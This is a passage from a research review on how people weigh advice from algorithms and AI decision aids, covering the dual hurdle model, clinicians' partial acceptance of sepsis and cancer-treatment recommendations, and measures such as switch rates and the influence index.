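Each of the four quantities (the two probabilities, the mean and the precision) can depend on the circumstances, such as whether the advice came from an algorithm or how far it is from the first estimate. In the first stage, compromising has a fixed score of 1, and the circumstances determine the scores for declining and adopting. Each response's probability is its share of the total score. If declining scores 1 and adopting scores 0.5, the total is 2.5, which gives the probabilities in the example: 40% for declining, 20% for adopting and 40% for compromising.

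This separation matters because the same change in the average can have two causes. Suppose a hospital tells doctors that its software has become more accurate, and the mean weight they give its advice rises from 0.40 to 0.50. One in ten doctors may have switched from ignoring the software to adopting its number, while the rest behaved as before. Or nobody may have switched, but the doctors who compromise moved 75% of the way towards the software's number instead of 50%. The second change fits the idea of a single range much better than the first.

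### Where the preference for algorithms appears

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested whether people use advice more when they think it comes from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164) and guessed again. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others read that it was the average of earlier participants' guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses. The mean weight of advice was 0.45 in the first group and 0.30 in the second.

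The researchers found similar gaps when participants predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive someone would find a potential date (0.38 against 0.26). Judging by these averages, people seem to lean somewhat further towards an algorithm's advice than towards other people's.

Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed the data with the dual hurdle model and found that the difference arose in the first stage, where people were more likely to adopt the advice outright when they thought it came from an algorithm. The second stage, which covers how far compromisers move, did not drive the difference.

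Himmelstein and Budescu's reanalysis also found that the professionals in the study, like the lay participants, were more likely to adopt advice in the first stage if it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues had compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in US national security, most of them government employees or contractors. Both groups guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and made three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, which made their forecasts less accurate. On average, the algorithm label made much less difference to them than to the online participants, and these low averages had hidden its effect in the first stage.

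Himmelstein and Budescu found something similar in their own forecasting data, where people adopted algorithmic advice more readily for events far in the future. They had missed this effect in their earlier analysis of the average weights.

The third reanalysis used an experiment by Schultze and colleagues, in which participants estimated the distances between European capitals. They gave less weight to advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it. In the dual hurdle model, the low weight on close advice came from the first stage, where people declined the advice. The general tendency to favour one's own estimate arose in the second stage, so people who compromise can still give advice too little weight.

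Himmelstein and Budescu call the first stage a low-effort decision and the second a high-effort judgment. That is plausible, but a set of weights can't show how hard anyone thought. One forecaster might spend an hour checking an advisor's reasoning before concluding that it was worthless, while another might take two seconds to average the advisor's estimate with their own.

It is also unclear how far the preference for algorithms extends. When people can choose their advisor, their preference may affect whom they ask more than how they use the advice. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) reports two experiments in which people forecasting world events first picked an advisor. They tended to pick one that combined human and algorithmic forecasts when they could, but how they revised their own forecasts did not depend on the kind of advisor they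 had picked.

### How often people compromise

The largest body of evidence on this question is the meta-analysis *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026), which applies the dual hurdle model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. People most often compromised, blending the advice with their own estimate, and fairly rarely adopted the advice in full. But responses varied widely across studies and participants, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

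This is good evidence against the idea that people nearly always choose one estimate over the other. It doesn't conflict with Soll and Larrick's results, because compromising can be the most common of the three responses even if people choose about half the time. In their experiments, roughly half of the responses fell between the two estimates. People rarely adopted the advice, so most of the other responses must have been people keeping their own answer.

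"Compromise" is also a broad category. In the model, moving 2% of the way towards the advice and moving 98% of the way are both compromises. Yet a planner who changes a forecast from 600 to 601 after seeing advice of 650 has almost ignored it.

The number of advisors may also matter. Rebholz (2022) reanalysed an experiment in which people could collect several pieces of advice before revising their estimate. Assuming that people compromised between their own belief and the whole set of advice predicted their revisions better than assuming that they chose one or the other.

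The most important finding for describing reliance is that people differ in how they use advice. If some mostly decline it and others mostly compromise between it and their own estimate, a single average weight on advice describes neither group, and a change that helps one group may not help the other.

### How a graded belief could look like a choice

A weight of exactly 0 or 1 on advice means that a person's final answer matched either their own first estimate or the advice. The person may not have chosen between the two, because several ordinary processes could turn a graded change of belief into clusters at 0 and 1.

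Rounding is the simplest case. Suppose two people first guess 100 and round their answers to multiples of 5. One always moves their belief 30% of the way towards the advice, and the other always 60%.

| Advice | Belief after moving 30% | Answer given | Apparent weight | Belief after moving 60% | Answer given | Apparent weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 101.5 | 100 | 0 | 103 | 105 | 1 |
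| 110 | 103 | 105 | 0.5 | 106 | 105 | 0.5 |
| 120 | 106 | 105 | 0.25 | 112 | 110 | 0.5 |
| 150 | 115 | 115 | 0.3 | 130 | 130 | 0.6 |

Both people always blend, but because of rounding, one seems to decline the advice when it is close and the other seems to adopt it. When the advice is 110, both seem to take a simple average. Rounding alone can therefore produce all three of Soll and Larrick's clusters. It matters less as the advice gets further from a person's own estimate, and by 150 we can see how much weight each person actually gives the advice.

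Reluctance to change one's answer would have a different effect. A forecaster may not bother to revise an estimate by two units, or may not want to look indecisive. People who are reluctant for these reasons would keep their first answer whenever the advice moves their belief only slightly. Like rounding, this could explain why people in the experiment on European capitals declined advice that was close to their own estimate. But it can't easily explain the cluster at 1, because someone who is changing their answer anyway might as well give the number they believe.

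Rewards can also turn a blend into a choice. In the song experiment, Logg and colleagues entered participants into a prize draw for each final answer that was exactly right. Suppose a participant thinks a song will reach number 20, sees the algorithm predict 12, and now thinks there is a 60% chance that it will be 12 and a 40% chance that it will be 20. Answering 12 gives them the best chance of an entry in the draw. If the researchers had instead penalised squared error, the best answer would have been about 15. The same belief would therefore look like full adoption under the prize draw and like a compromise under the squared-error penalty. Some of the extra adoption of algorithmic advice might reflect a modest increase in confidence, just enough to make the algorithm's number the best bet.

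When researchers truncate weights, changing those below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1, they enlarge the clusters at those two values. In a study by Love and colleagues, 89 students and online participants judged the proportions of blue and orange dots in a display. They answered with a slider, saw a recommendation, answered again, and then learned the correct proportion. The weights had clear peaks at 0 and 1 with the usual truncation, but the peaks disappeared without it because 26% of the weights had fallen outside that range.

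That can't be the main explanation for Soll and Larrick's clusters, since only 4.6% of their weights fell outside the range, as Love and colleagues acknowledge. A slider can also make a choice look like a blend. Someone who wants to keep an answer of 50% may put the slider at 50.4% the second time, and if the advice was 51%, this slip gives them a weight of 0.4. Typed numbers avoid that problem but make rounding more likely.

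Love and colleagues concluded that most people used a fairly stable weighted average of their own estimate and the advice. They plotted how far each participant moved against how far away the advice was. A straight line fitted best for 77 of the 89 participants in at least one of the experiment's two main phases, and for 36 in both. The two alternatives they tested were curves in which people gave distant advice either more or less weight, and they did not fit a model in which people sometimes kept their own estimate and sometimes adopted the advice. Someone who adopts the advice 30% of the time and otherwise keeps their own estimate would also produce a line with a slope of about 0.3, though with the points scattered widely around it. The two plots they published look more like averaging, but the formal comparison doesn't rule out a mixture of keeping and adopting.

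The task may also have encouraged blending. Participants made the same kind of judgment about 100 times and after each one saw how accurate they and the advice had been. In most advice experiments, people answer a few unrelated questions and never find out who was right.

### Doctors with a cancer-risk calculator

Most of these experiments used students or online volunteers. The best evidence about professionals comes from *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022), in which 157 British general practitioners each read descriptions of 20 invented patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. For each patient, the doctor estimated how many people out of 100 with the same symptoms and risk factors would have the disease. The doctor then saw the estimate from QCancer, a validated calculator already available in general practice software, and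 gave a second estimate.

The doctors chose between their own estimate and the calculator's more often than they compromised. They kept their first estimate in 29.0% of responses, adopted the calculator's in 27.2%, and compromised in about 44%, which made compromise the most common of the three responses. Few responses gave the two estimates nearly equal weight, even though the mean weight of advice was 0.54. Only 12% of the weights were between 0.4 and 0.6, fewer than if the doctors had picked weights at random.

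The doctors adopted the advice two to three times as often as participants in earlier studies of human advice. Pálfi and colleagues suggest this is because the advice came from an evidence-based calculator. The doctors had also volunteered for a study they knew was about algorithms, so they may have been unusually open to the advice. The national security professionals, who gave advice little weight, knew only that their advice came from an unnamed algorithm.

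The researchers made doctors retype any estimate they wanted to keep, so keeping an answer was no easier than changing it. The physical effort of revising is therefore a poor explanation for the cluster at 0. Mental effort could still matter, because the doctor's first estimate and the calculator's were both on the screen, and copying either was easier than working out a number in between.

Truncation can't explain the clusters either, since it affected only about 3% of responses. Rounding probably explains some of them. The doctors had to answer in whole numbers, and half of the patients had a calculated risk of about 4% or less. A doctor whose first estimate was 3% had no number in between to choose if the calculator's was 2%. But the doctors' first estimates differed from the calculator's by an average of 16.5 percentage points, so many cases did leave room to compromise.

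The doctors also gave a range they were almost certain contained the true figure. After seeing the calculator's estimate, they narrowed this range in 41% of responses and widened it in 17%. The dual hurdle model uses only the best guess, so if a doctor kept an estimate of 10 but widened the range from 5–15 to 5–25, the model would count this as declining the advice.

To separate choosing from blending, researchers would need many typed estimates from each professional, with decimals allowed and advice at many different distances from the professional's own estimate. If rounding causes the clusters, they should fade as the advice gets further away. If the cause is that changing an estimate takes effort, the cluster at 0 should shrink when accuracy earns a larger reward, while the cluster at 1 should hardly change. Clusters that remained in both tests would be much better evidence that people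 choose. The researchers should also reward estimates for being close rather than exact. Asking for a range each time would let them distinguish people who dismissed the advice from those who took it seriously but kept the same best guess.

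## What intensive care doctors do with recommendations that have several parts

The general practitioners who used the cancer-risk calculator had only one number to revise. A recommendation for treating sepsis usually includes at least two doses, one of fluid and one of a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), and the timing matters too. A doctor can follow one part and reject another, which researchers can't observe in an experiment with a single estimate.

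### Why sepsis treatment is a good test

When an AI recommends treatment for sepsis, a doctor either starts a vasopressor or doesn't, which fits the view that accepting and overriding advice are opposites. But the doctor can also accept the advice partially, by moving a dose part of the way towards the AI's, and this fits the view that the two form a range.

Doctors also treat sepsis in steps. They often give fluid, watch the blood pressure for an hour or two, and then decide whether the patient needs a vasopressor. Suppose the AI recommends both at once, and the doctor gives the fluid now and plans to add the vasopressor if the fluid doesn't work. The doctor seems at first to have overridden half the recommendation, but may have followed all of it two hours later.

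Nobody knows the best treatment for a given patient. Excess fluid can build up in the lungs, vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm, and the guidelines leave a lot to the doctor's judgment. In the Imperial simulation, Festor and colleagues found that doctors with the same information chose widely different first doses. A doctor can therefore take the AI's plan seriously without thinking their own was wrong, which may make compromise more common here than in tasks with a known answer.

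A recommendation with two parts also needs a separate weight of advice for each part. Suppose two doctors both plan to give 100 millilitres of fluid an hour and no vasopressor, and the AI recommends 200 millilitres an hour and a small dose of the vasopressor noradrenaline. One doctor gives all the recommended fluid and no noradrenaline, so the weights are 1 and 0. The other gives 150 millilitres an hour and half the recommended noradrenaline, so both weights are 0.5. The two weights average 0.5 for each doctor, although the first chose either the AI's plan or their own for each treatment and the second blended them.

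### Whole and partial acceptance on the same task

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians from a US hospital system to think aloud while deciding how to treat four past patients. Fifteen were attendings, the most senior doctors. The other nine were either doctors in specialist training or advanced practice providers, who make treatment decisions but aren't doctors.

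The recommendations came from a version of the AI Clinician that the researchers trained on the records of about 18,000 sepsis patients. The model sorts patients into 750 states. For each state, it compares the 25 possible pairings of five fluid levels with five vasopressor levels and recommends the one with the best estimated effect on survival.

Each clinician treated one patient without the AI and three with it, which gave 72 assisted decisions. The AI gave exact doses, but the clinicians chose only whether to increase, reduce or leave each treatment unchanged. The researchers picked moments when the AI's recommendation differed from what clinicians had most often done for similar patients.

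Clinicians chose the same as the AI for both treatments in about 42% of assisted decisions, compared with 33% when they couldn't see its recommendation. This difference may understate the AI's effect, because clinicians also made the usual choice less often when they saw its recommendation. With the AI, 50% of decisions matched what most attendings chose unaided, compared with 63% without it. Only six of the 36 assisted decisions that departed from the attendings' usual choice fully matched the AI, so most of these decisions must have fallen between the two or been something else entirely. None of these differences was statistically significant.

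The researchers then found four patterns in the transcripts. Clinicians who ignored the AI said nothing to suggest that it had affected any decision. Those who negotiated judged each part of the recommendation separately, following some and rejecting, changing or delaying others. Those who considered the AI either followed the whole recommendation or made the decision themselves. Those who relied on it, a pattern the researchers also call "trust", accepted at least part of every recommendation.

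| Pattern | Clinicians | Assisted decisions | AI had no apparent effect | Followed in part | Followed in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiate | 12 | 36 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Consider | 3 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Rely | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The opposites view would predict the "consider" pattern, which is also conditional reliance. One of these clinicians felt ambivalent about a patient with slightly low blood pressure and followed the AI's recommendation, but confidently dismissed a recommended vasopressor dose for another patient.

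The negotiators had the same four patients and the same AI as the other clinicians, but they followed only part of the recommendation in a third of their decisions. So the task left clinicians free to accept a recommendation whole, reject it, or follow part of it. Their behavior conflicts with both the claim that reliance on this kind of advice is always all-or-nothing and the claim that it is always partial.

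The patterns are less convincing as types of people, because each clinician made only three assisted decisions. Someone who follows part of the advice a third of the time has about a 30% chance (two thirds cubed) of never doing so in three decisions, so a few of the clinicians who seemed to ignore or consider the AI may have been negotiators. The negotiators ignored half of the recommendations and followed six completely. Seniority didn't explain the differences, since both clinicians who always relied on the AI were attendings.

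### What the partial decisions consisted of

Some negotiation was a set of yes-or-no choices. One clinician followed a recommendation to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient hadn't had any fluid and decided to give some as well. A defender of the opposites view could say that this clinician accepted one recommendation and overrode another that came with it. That seems right, so partial reliance on a whole plan isn't enough to refute the view, and we have to look at how people treat each part.

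Doses are harder to describe in this way. The negotiators discussed the AI's exact doses in 12 of their 36 decisions, most often to reject them. But one said that when they agreed with the AI on the general plan, they were more willing to let it decide how much fluid to give, because that left them one less decision to make. This clinician relied on the AI for the amount of fluid, but not for the decision to give it.

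The limited choice of answers hid some of these disagreements. One of the AI's fluid levels was 75 millilitres over four hours, which a clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". If that clinician had wanted to give a litre, their answer of "increase fluids" would still have counted as a match with the AI.

Whether the AI recommends a higher or lower dose than usual may matter too. In the earlier experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors' doses varied more when the AI recommended a higher dose than doctors usually gave, and less when it recommended a lower one. This may be because doctors agree more readily to reduce a dose than to raise it. However, doses can't go below zero, so low ones will tend to bunch together anyway.

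Timing is the hardest part for either view to account for. One clinician didn't really disagree with a small dose of noradrenaline but would have started with fluid and added the drug within a couple of hours if the patient didn't respond. The clinician accepted the drug only if fluid failed, which might never happen, so "half accepted" describes the decision poorly.

Eleven of the 24 clinicians also said they would want to collect more information at the bedside. One explained that if the AI disagreed about fluid, they would raise the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded, do an ultrasound, and then decide. The simulation didn't allow this. On a real ward, disagreement with the AI might often lead to a test, and the result would settle the treatment.

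### Changing a plan without following a recommendation

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) studied smaller steps in doctors' reasoning. Researchers joined six care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals and interviewed clinicians afterwards. They then asked 25 fellows, who are qualified doctors training as specialists, to think aloud about four complicated sepsis patients. Each fellow treated three patients with the AI and one without it, and described their plans in their own words instead of choosing from a menu.

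The AI found the 100 past patients most similar to the current one and used them to provide up to eight kinds of information:

- features that the patient shared with similar patients
- unusual features
- the risk of a bad outcome, such as death
- whether that risk differed with the treatment
- how often other doctors had chosen a plan
- whether those doctors had largely agreed
- the mention of a possible plan
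- a recommended plan

The researchers identified 11 ways in which this information affected the fellows' thinking. Four of them concern agreement and disagreement.

Confirmation is when a doctor already has a plan and feels surer of it after seeing that the AI agrees. Acceptance is when a doctor has no plan yet and adopts the AI's. All six fellows who saw a recommendation to wean one patient off a second vasopressor accepted it, but most of the other fellows also favoured this, so the AI may not have made much difference. Fellows rarely accepted information that went against their first assessment. When they did, it was because something surprising in it made them think differently about the patient.

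In adaptation, a doctor changes the AI's plan to suit their own way of practising. When the AI recommended a second vasopressor, several fellows preferred to give fluid first and add the drug only if that failed.

In a justified rejection, a doctor disagrees with the AI and gives reasons that help develop their own plan. For example, the AI favoured giving a patient neither fluid nor vasopressors. One fellow disagreed, thought about why this patient needed a vasopressor, and arrived at a possible diagnosis of kidney failure caused by liver disease. This gave the fellow a better reason for the drug, so the advice had helped the fellow's reasoning even though the final plan was not close to the AI's.

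The clearest sign of influence was in the case of a man in his seventies who needed more and more oxygen, possibly because he had too much fluid in his body. Every version of the AI for this patient mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid. Of the 19 fellows who saw one of these versions, 12 considered diuretics and nine gave them. Only one of the six fellows without the AI considered them. With groups this small, chance alone would produce such a lopsided result about 7% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive.

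Some of these versions listed diuretics only as an option, so the fellows may have needed a reminder more than a recommendation, and a printed checklist might have worked just as well. The AI would still have influenced them, but it would be odd to call that deference.

The parts of a plan can also affect each other. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* describes one fellow who planned to give this patient no fluid and stop the second vasopressor. The fellow tried out plans on the AI, saw that patients given diuretics had better predicted survival, and decided to give diuretics. But removing fluid from a patient whose blood pressure needed support felt bold, so the fellow now kept both vasopressors, seeing no hurry to stop one. Scoring each drug separately would miss that following the AI on diuretics had changed the plan for the vasopressors.

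In another case, the AI's information led fellows away from the plan the AI would have recommended. The patient was a woman in her sixties with low blood pressure. One version of the AI listed her unusual features, including a history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with fluid. But according to her notes, a recent heart scan had shown no valve disease. Four of the five fellows who saw the list investigated the contradiction, concluded that the valve disease had resolved, and decided she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six fellows without the AI gave her more than a litre.

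The fellows used a fact from the AI to reach a bolder plan by their own reasoning. The AI's calculations would have favoured the opposite, but the fellows hadn't overridden them, because their version of the AI never showed them those calculations. This case doesn't fit the view that relying on AI advice and overriding it are opposites, or the view that they form one range.

### How far to believe what doctors say

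Most of this evidence depends on doctors describing their own thinking, and they may not notice everything that affects it. The 2023 study counted a clinician as ignoring the AI if nothing in the transcript suggested that it affected the decision. In three of those 21 decisions, the clinician never mentioned the recommendation. It may have had no effect, or the clinician may have been influenced by it without saying so.

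Some clinicians in that group did say the AI affected their confidence. One gave fluid as planned but said the AI had made them think harder than usual about starting a vasopressor. "Ignore" therefore describes these clinicians' actions more accurately than their thinking.

The diuretics case gives a more direct reason for caution. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* reports that the fellows gave differing accounts of how the AI had influenced them, but comparing them with fellows who had no AI revealed a pattern that those accounts didn't. This matters for confirmation because the researchers left out cases in which a fellow agreed with the AI but denied that it had made any difference, and some of those denials may have been wrong.

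Thinking aloud can also change how doctors make decisions. A doctor who has to explain a decision to a researcher may discuss a recommendation that they would normally glance at and forget. The fellows had heard that expert clinicians had validated the AI and that its information was "generally accurate", which probably encouraged them to take it seriously.

Other methods have problems too. Nagendran and colleagues recorded only doses and questionnaire answers, and acknowledged that they couldn't see how doctors had reached their decisions. They suggested think-aloud studies as one way to find out. Transcripts can show that a doctor might treat a recommendation as a reminder or a prompt for a new diagnosis, but researchers need larger groups and a comparison without AI to measure how often this happens.

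### A larger experiment

The same research group provided both in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. In this experiment, 228 US critical care physicians each decided how they would treat four to six difficult cases, choosing from 14 to 16 plans for the next four hours of care. Some plans were conditional, such as giving fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the fluid didn't work. Five specialists had rated every plan without seeing the AI's advice, and the researchers counted the top-rated plans as optimal.

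One group of physicians received a single recommended treatment plan. They chose exactly that plan 26.8% of the time, while physicians working without AI happened to choose it 8.0% of the time. Another 33.2% of their choices matched the AI on one treatment and were one step away on the other. If each choice were recorded only as an acceptance or an override, almost three quarters would count as overrides, but nearly half of those were only one step from the AI's plan.

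Many physicians would have chosen an adjacent plan anyway, since they did so 33.3% of the time without AI, almost exactly as often as with it. But the overall figure combines two opposite changes. The share of adjacent plans fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor. The rise wasn't statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two changes was.

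The physicians seem to have been less discerning about accepting recommendations whole. Their shift towards the exact plan did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. They were better at modifying poor advice, where adjacent plans were far more likely to be optimal than distant ones. Overall, they chose an optimal plan 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI. Physicians without AI chose one 47.1% of the time, which was not significantly lower than the 56.3% with AI.

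The researchers think that physicians reconsidered the case when the AI disagreed with them, then moved towards its plan without accepting all of it. This is plausible, and a few physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder. But the experiment didn't record what each physician planned before seeing the advice. A physician whose final plan was close to the AI's may have moved towards it, or may have reconsidered the case and concluded that a similar plan was best. Only the first would be partial reliance in the usual sense.

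Physicians also tended to accept the AI's fluid plan while changing its vasopressor plan. The researchers suggest this is because doctors are less certain about fluid. If so, a doctor can follow the part of a single recommendation they are unsure about and override the part they feel they know.

### Changing one dose of radiation

Cancer treatment is a simpler comparison because the recommendation can be a single dose. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 13 doctors from two US cancer centres set the radiation dose for the rest of a patient's treatment. Nine doctors each assessed eight lung cancer patients and eight each assessed nine liver cancer patients (four doctors did both), for a total of 144 decisions. The doctors chose a dose, saw the AI's recommendation and its predictions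 for a range of doses, and then chose again.

Doctors changed 57% of the lung doses and 47% of the liver doses. Most changes were toward the AI's dose, and doctors tended to make larger changes when their first dose was further from the AI's (correlations of 0.53 for lung and 0.60 for liver). We would expect this if relying on AI advice and overriding it form one range.

But part of the correlation may come from how the researchers calculated it. Suppose a doctor usually gives 2.5 gray (the unit of radiation dose) per session, but happens to enter 2.8 the first time and goes back to 2.5 the second. If the AI recommended 2.4, the doctor appears to have moved most of the way towards it, even if the advice had no effect. The second screen didn't show the doctor's first dose, which makes such accidental changes more likely.

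The correlation also can't show whether individual doctors compromised, since a mixture of full adoption and no movement could produce it too.

Two of the nine doctors never changed a lung dose. One of them got the maximum trust score of 5 for every recommendation, so a doctor could trust the AI without changing a dose. That doctor's initial doses may already have been close to the AI's. Across all the doctors, higher trust went with final doses closer to the AI's, but this was partly a result of the scoring, because two of the five points on the trust scale were for agreeing with the recommended dose.

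The other doctor objected that several major trials had found no benefit from raising the dose in lung cancer, a reason to distrust a whole class of recommendations whatever the details of the patient. But the same doctor changed two liver doses. In one case they went from 7 gray to 4 when the AI recommended 4.2, a weight of advice of about 1.07, and commented on the AI's prediction that the chance of controlling the tumour would be nearly the same at any dose. Judged by the dose changes, this doctor ignored the AI on lung cancer and adopted its advice on a liver patient, but in both cases they seem to have been judging the evidence for a higher dose.

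## Whether a matching decision shows that the advice was relied on

If the radiation study had recorded only the final doses, the trusting doctor who never changed a lung dose might have seemed to rely on the AI more than anyone, simply because the doctor's doses had matched the AI's from the start.

People often reach the AI's answer without its help. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) draws on ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfake videos. In cases where one person working alone had disagreed with the AI, a second person working alone matched the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. None of these matches could be reliance, because the second person never saw the advice. By comparison, people who disagreed with the AI and then saw its correct answer adopted it only 34%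 of the time.

### Agreement rates and switch rates

The agreement rate is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the rate doesn't distinguish people who relied on the advice from people whose own judgment happened to agree with it.

Researchers observe the reliance level as the switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. Calculating it requires the person's first answer, which Guo and colleagues assume the researcher has.

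The two rates can give very different impressions of the same people. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists each judge 24 images of skin lesions. The dermatologists placed a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant", saw the AI's rating on the same scale, and could then move their own. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, but not that the researchers had made its advice wrong on five of the images.

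Participants switched in only 221 of the 1,953 cases (11%) where their first answer differed from the AI's. Their final answers matched the AI's about 67% of the time, which looks like fairly heavy use of the advice, but their first answers had already matched 64% of the time.

The switch rate doesn't show whether people switched to right or wrong answers, and it misses anyone who moved towards the advice without switching to it. It can also be based on very few cases. For example, a doctor who disagrees with the AI twice and switches once has a switch rate of 50%.

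Both rates are harder to apply to conversations with a chatbot. A person may ask several questions before forming a view, so there is no clear first answer. Ibrahim and colleagues also ask how to classify someone who accepts a chatbot's argument but not its recommendation. By the agreement rate, that person rejected the advice, although the argument may have changed how they saw the whole problem.

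### When nobody recorded a first answer

In four of the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues used, one group saw the AI's advice from the start and another group never saw it. The researchers estimated how often people accepted the advice by comparing the two groups on each case:

acceptance rate = fall in disagreement with the AI / disagreement in the group without the AI

Suppose the AI calls a hotel review fake. Among people who don't see the AI's answer, 60% call the review genuine, compared with 45% of those who do. Disagreement with the AI has fallen by 15 percentage points out of a possible 60, so the estimated acceptance rate is 25%.

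This is a sensible way to use incomplete records, but it measures only the net change. If 20% of the group moved towards the AI's answer and 5% moved away from it, the calculation would use only the difference of 15 percentage points. Like any comparison between groups, it also can't show which people the advice influenced.

Another problem is that chance differences between the groups can inflate the average acceptance rate. Berger and colleagues set the rate to zero when disagreement was higher in the group with the AI. Suppose the advice has no effect on two reviews. Disagreement is 50% on both in the group without the AI, but by chance it is 40% on one and 60% on the other in the group with the AI. The estimates would be 20% and 0%, an average of 10% even though nobody accepted the advice. But the researchers also entered a zero whenever everyone without the AI already agreed with it,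 which lowers the average.

### Right and wrong answers before and after the advice

The dermatologist's first answer, the AI's answer and the dermatologist's final answer could each be right or wrong, and Küper and colleagues counted how often each of the eight combinations occurred.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | What happened | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Followed correct advice | 139 |
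| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected correct advice | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Rejected wrong advice | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Followed wrong advice | 82 |
| Right | Right | Right | Kept a right answer that the AI shared | 2,847 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Kept a wrong answer that the AI shared | 543 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Abandoned a right answer that the AI shared | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Abandoned a wrong answer that the AI shared | 3 |

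Schemmer and colleagues built two measures on the first four rows. Correct AI reliance is how often people change a wrong answer after correct advice:

139 / (139 + 1,245) = 10.0%

Correct self-reliance is how often people keep a right answer after wrong advice:

487 / (487 + 82) = 85.6%

The two measures need to be read together, because someone who never changes an answer scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, and someone who always follows the AI scores the reverse. The dermatologists rarely changed their answers, so their 86% isn't good evidence that they could recognise bad advice. Their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65%, although following the AI every time would have raised it to 79%.

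By these figures, the dermatologists followed wrong advice (14%) more often than correct advice (10%), yet on average they moved their sliders slightly further towards correct advice. The scoring probably explains much of this conflict, because it counted any answer in the middle of the scale as wrong. Suppose a lesion is malignant, so only answers above 60 are right. A dermatologist at 65 who sees the AI's wrong answer of 20 and moves to 60 has moved only 11% of the way towards it, but counts as having followed wrong advice. A dermatologist at 35 who sees a correct answer of 80 has to move 58% of the way to count as having followed it.

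### Measuring influence in four medical studies

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should measure how much AI advice changes people's judgments. They reanalysed four medical studies with about 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions. In each study, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final diagnosis.

One of their measures, the influence index, is the rise in agreement with the AI after people see its advice, with both levels of agreement corrected for chance. The correction is necessary because two people who guess will sometimes give the same answer. In its simplest form, it is

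corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means that two people agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree. The influence index is then

influence index = corrected agreement after the advice − corrected agreement before it

Suppose a doctor reads 100 scans and switches to the AI's answer on ten of them. The result depends on how common the finding is.

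| | Common finding | Rare finding |
|---|---|---|
| Scans on which the doctor reports it (the AI reports it equally often) | 50 | 10 |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Agreement before the advice | 70% | 84% |
| Agreement after the advice | 80% | 94% |
| Corrected agreement before | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Corrected agreement after | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Influence index | 0.20 | 0.56 |

The doctor changes ten answers in each case, but the index is almost three times as high for the rare finding. That makes it risky to compare the index between medical tasks.

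The index does have an advantage over the switch rate. A doctor who looks at the same scans twice will change some answers for no reason. The switch rate counts every change from disagreement to agreement with the advice, while the index subtracts changes in the other direction, so random changes should roughly cancel out. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was right.

| Study | Clinicians | Agreement rate | Changed to the AI's answer (share of all cases) | Influence index |
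|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Heart traces | 21 | 79% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 72% | 19% | 0.27 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 3% | 0.00 |

Agreement was highest for the endoscopy videos, but their index was half as high as for the spine X-rays. Agreement was nearly identical for the X-rays and the knee scans, but influence was very different.

The individual figures are less certain than that contrast. The X-ray study had only 84 cases, from seven doctors and 12 images. The zero for the knee scans is also hard to reconcile with Campagner and colleagues' breakdown for the same radiologists, where every subgroup has a positive index, between 0.03 and 0.18. It seems safer to say that the AI had little influence on these radiologists than that it had none.

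The heart study also shows that agreement rates can hide differences in how much advice influences each group. When the AI gave advice without an explanation, novices' final answers matched the AI's 82% of the time and experts' 72%. But novices changed to the AI's answer in 25% of cases and experts in only 6%, and the influence index was 0.41 for novices and 0.13 for experts.

Campagner and colleagues also try to detect influence on people who agreed with the AI from the start. Their measure of appropriate reliance gives credit if a person's confidence rises when they and the AI are both right, or falls when both are wrong. This is a good idea in principle, but a radiologist who is right and already completely confident can't become more confident, so they get no credit for agreeing with correct advice. Low scores may therefore partly reflect doctors who didn't need the AI.

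### Different ways of rejecting a diagnosis

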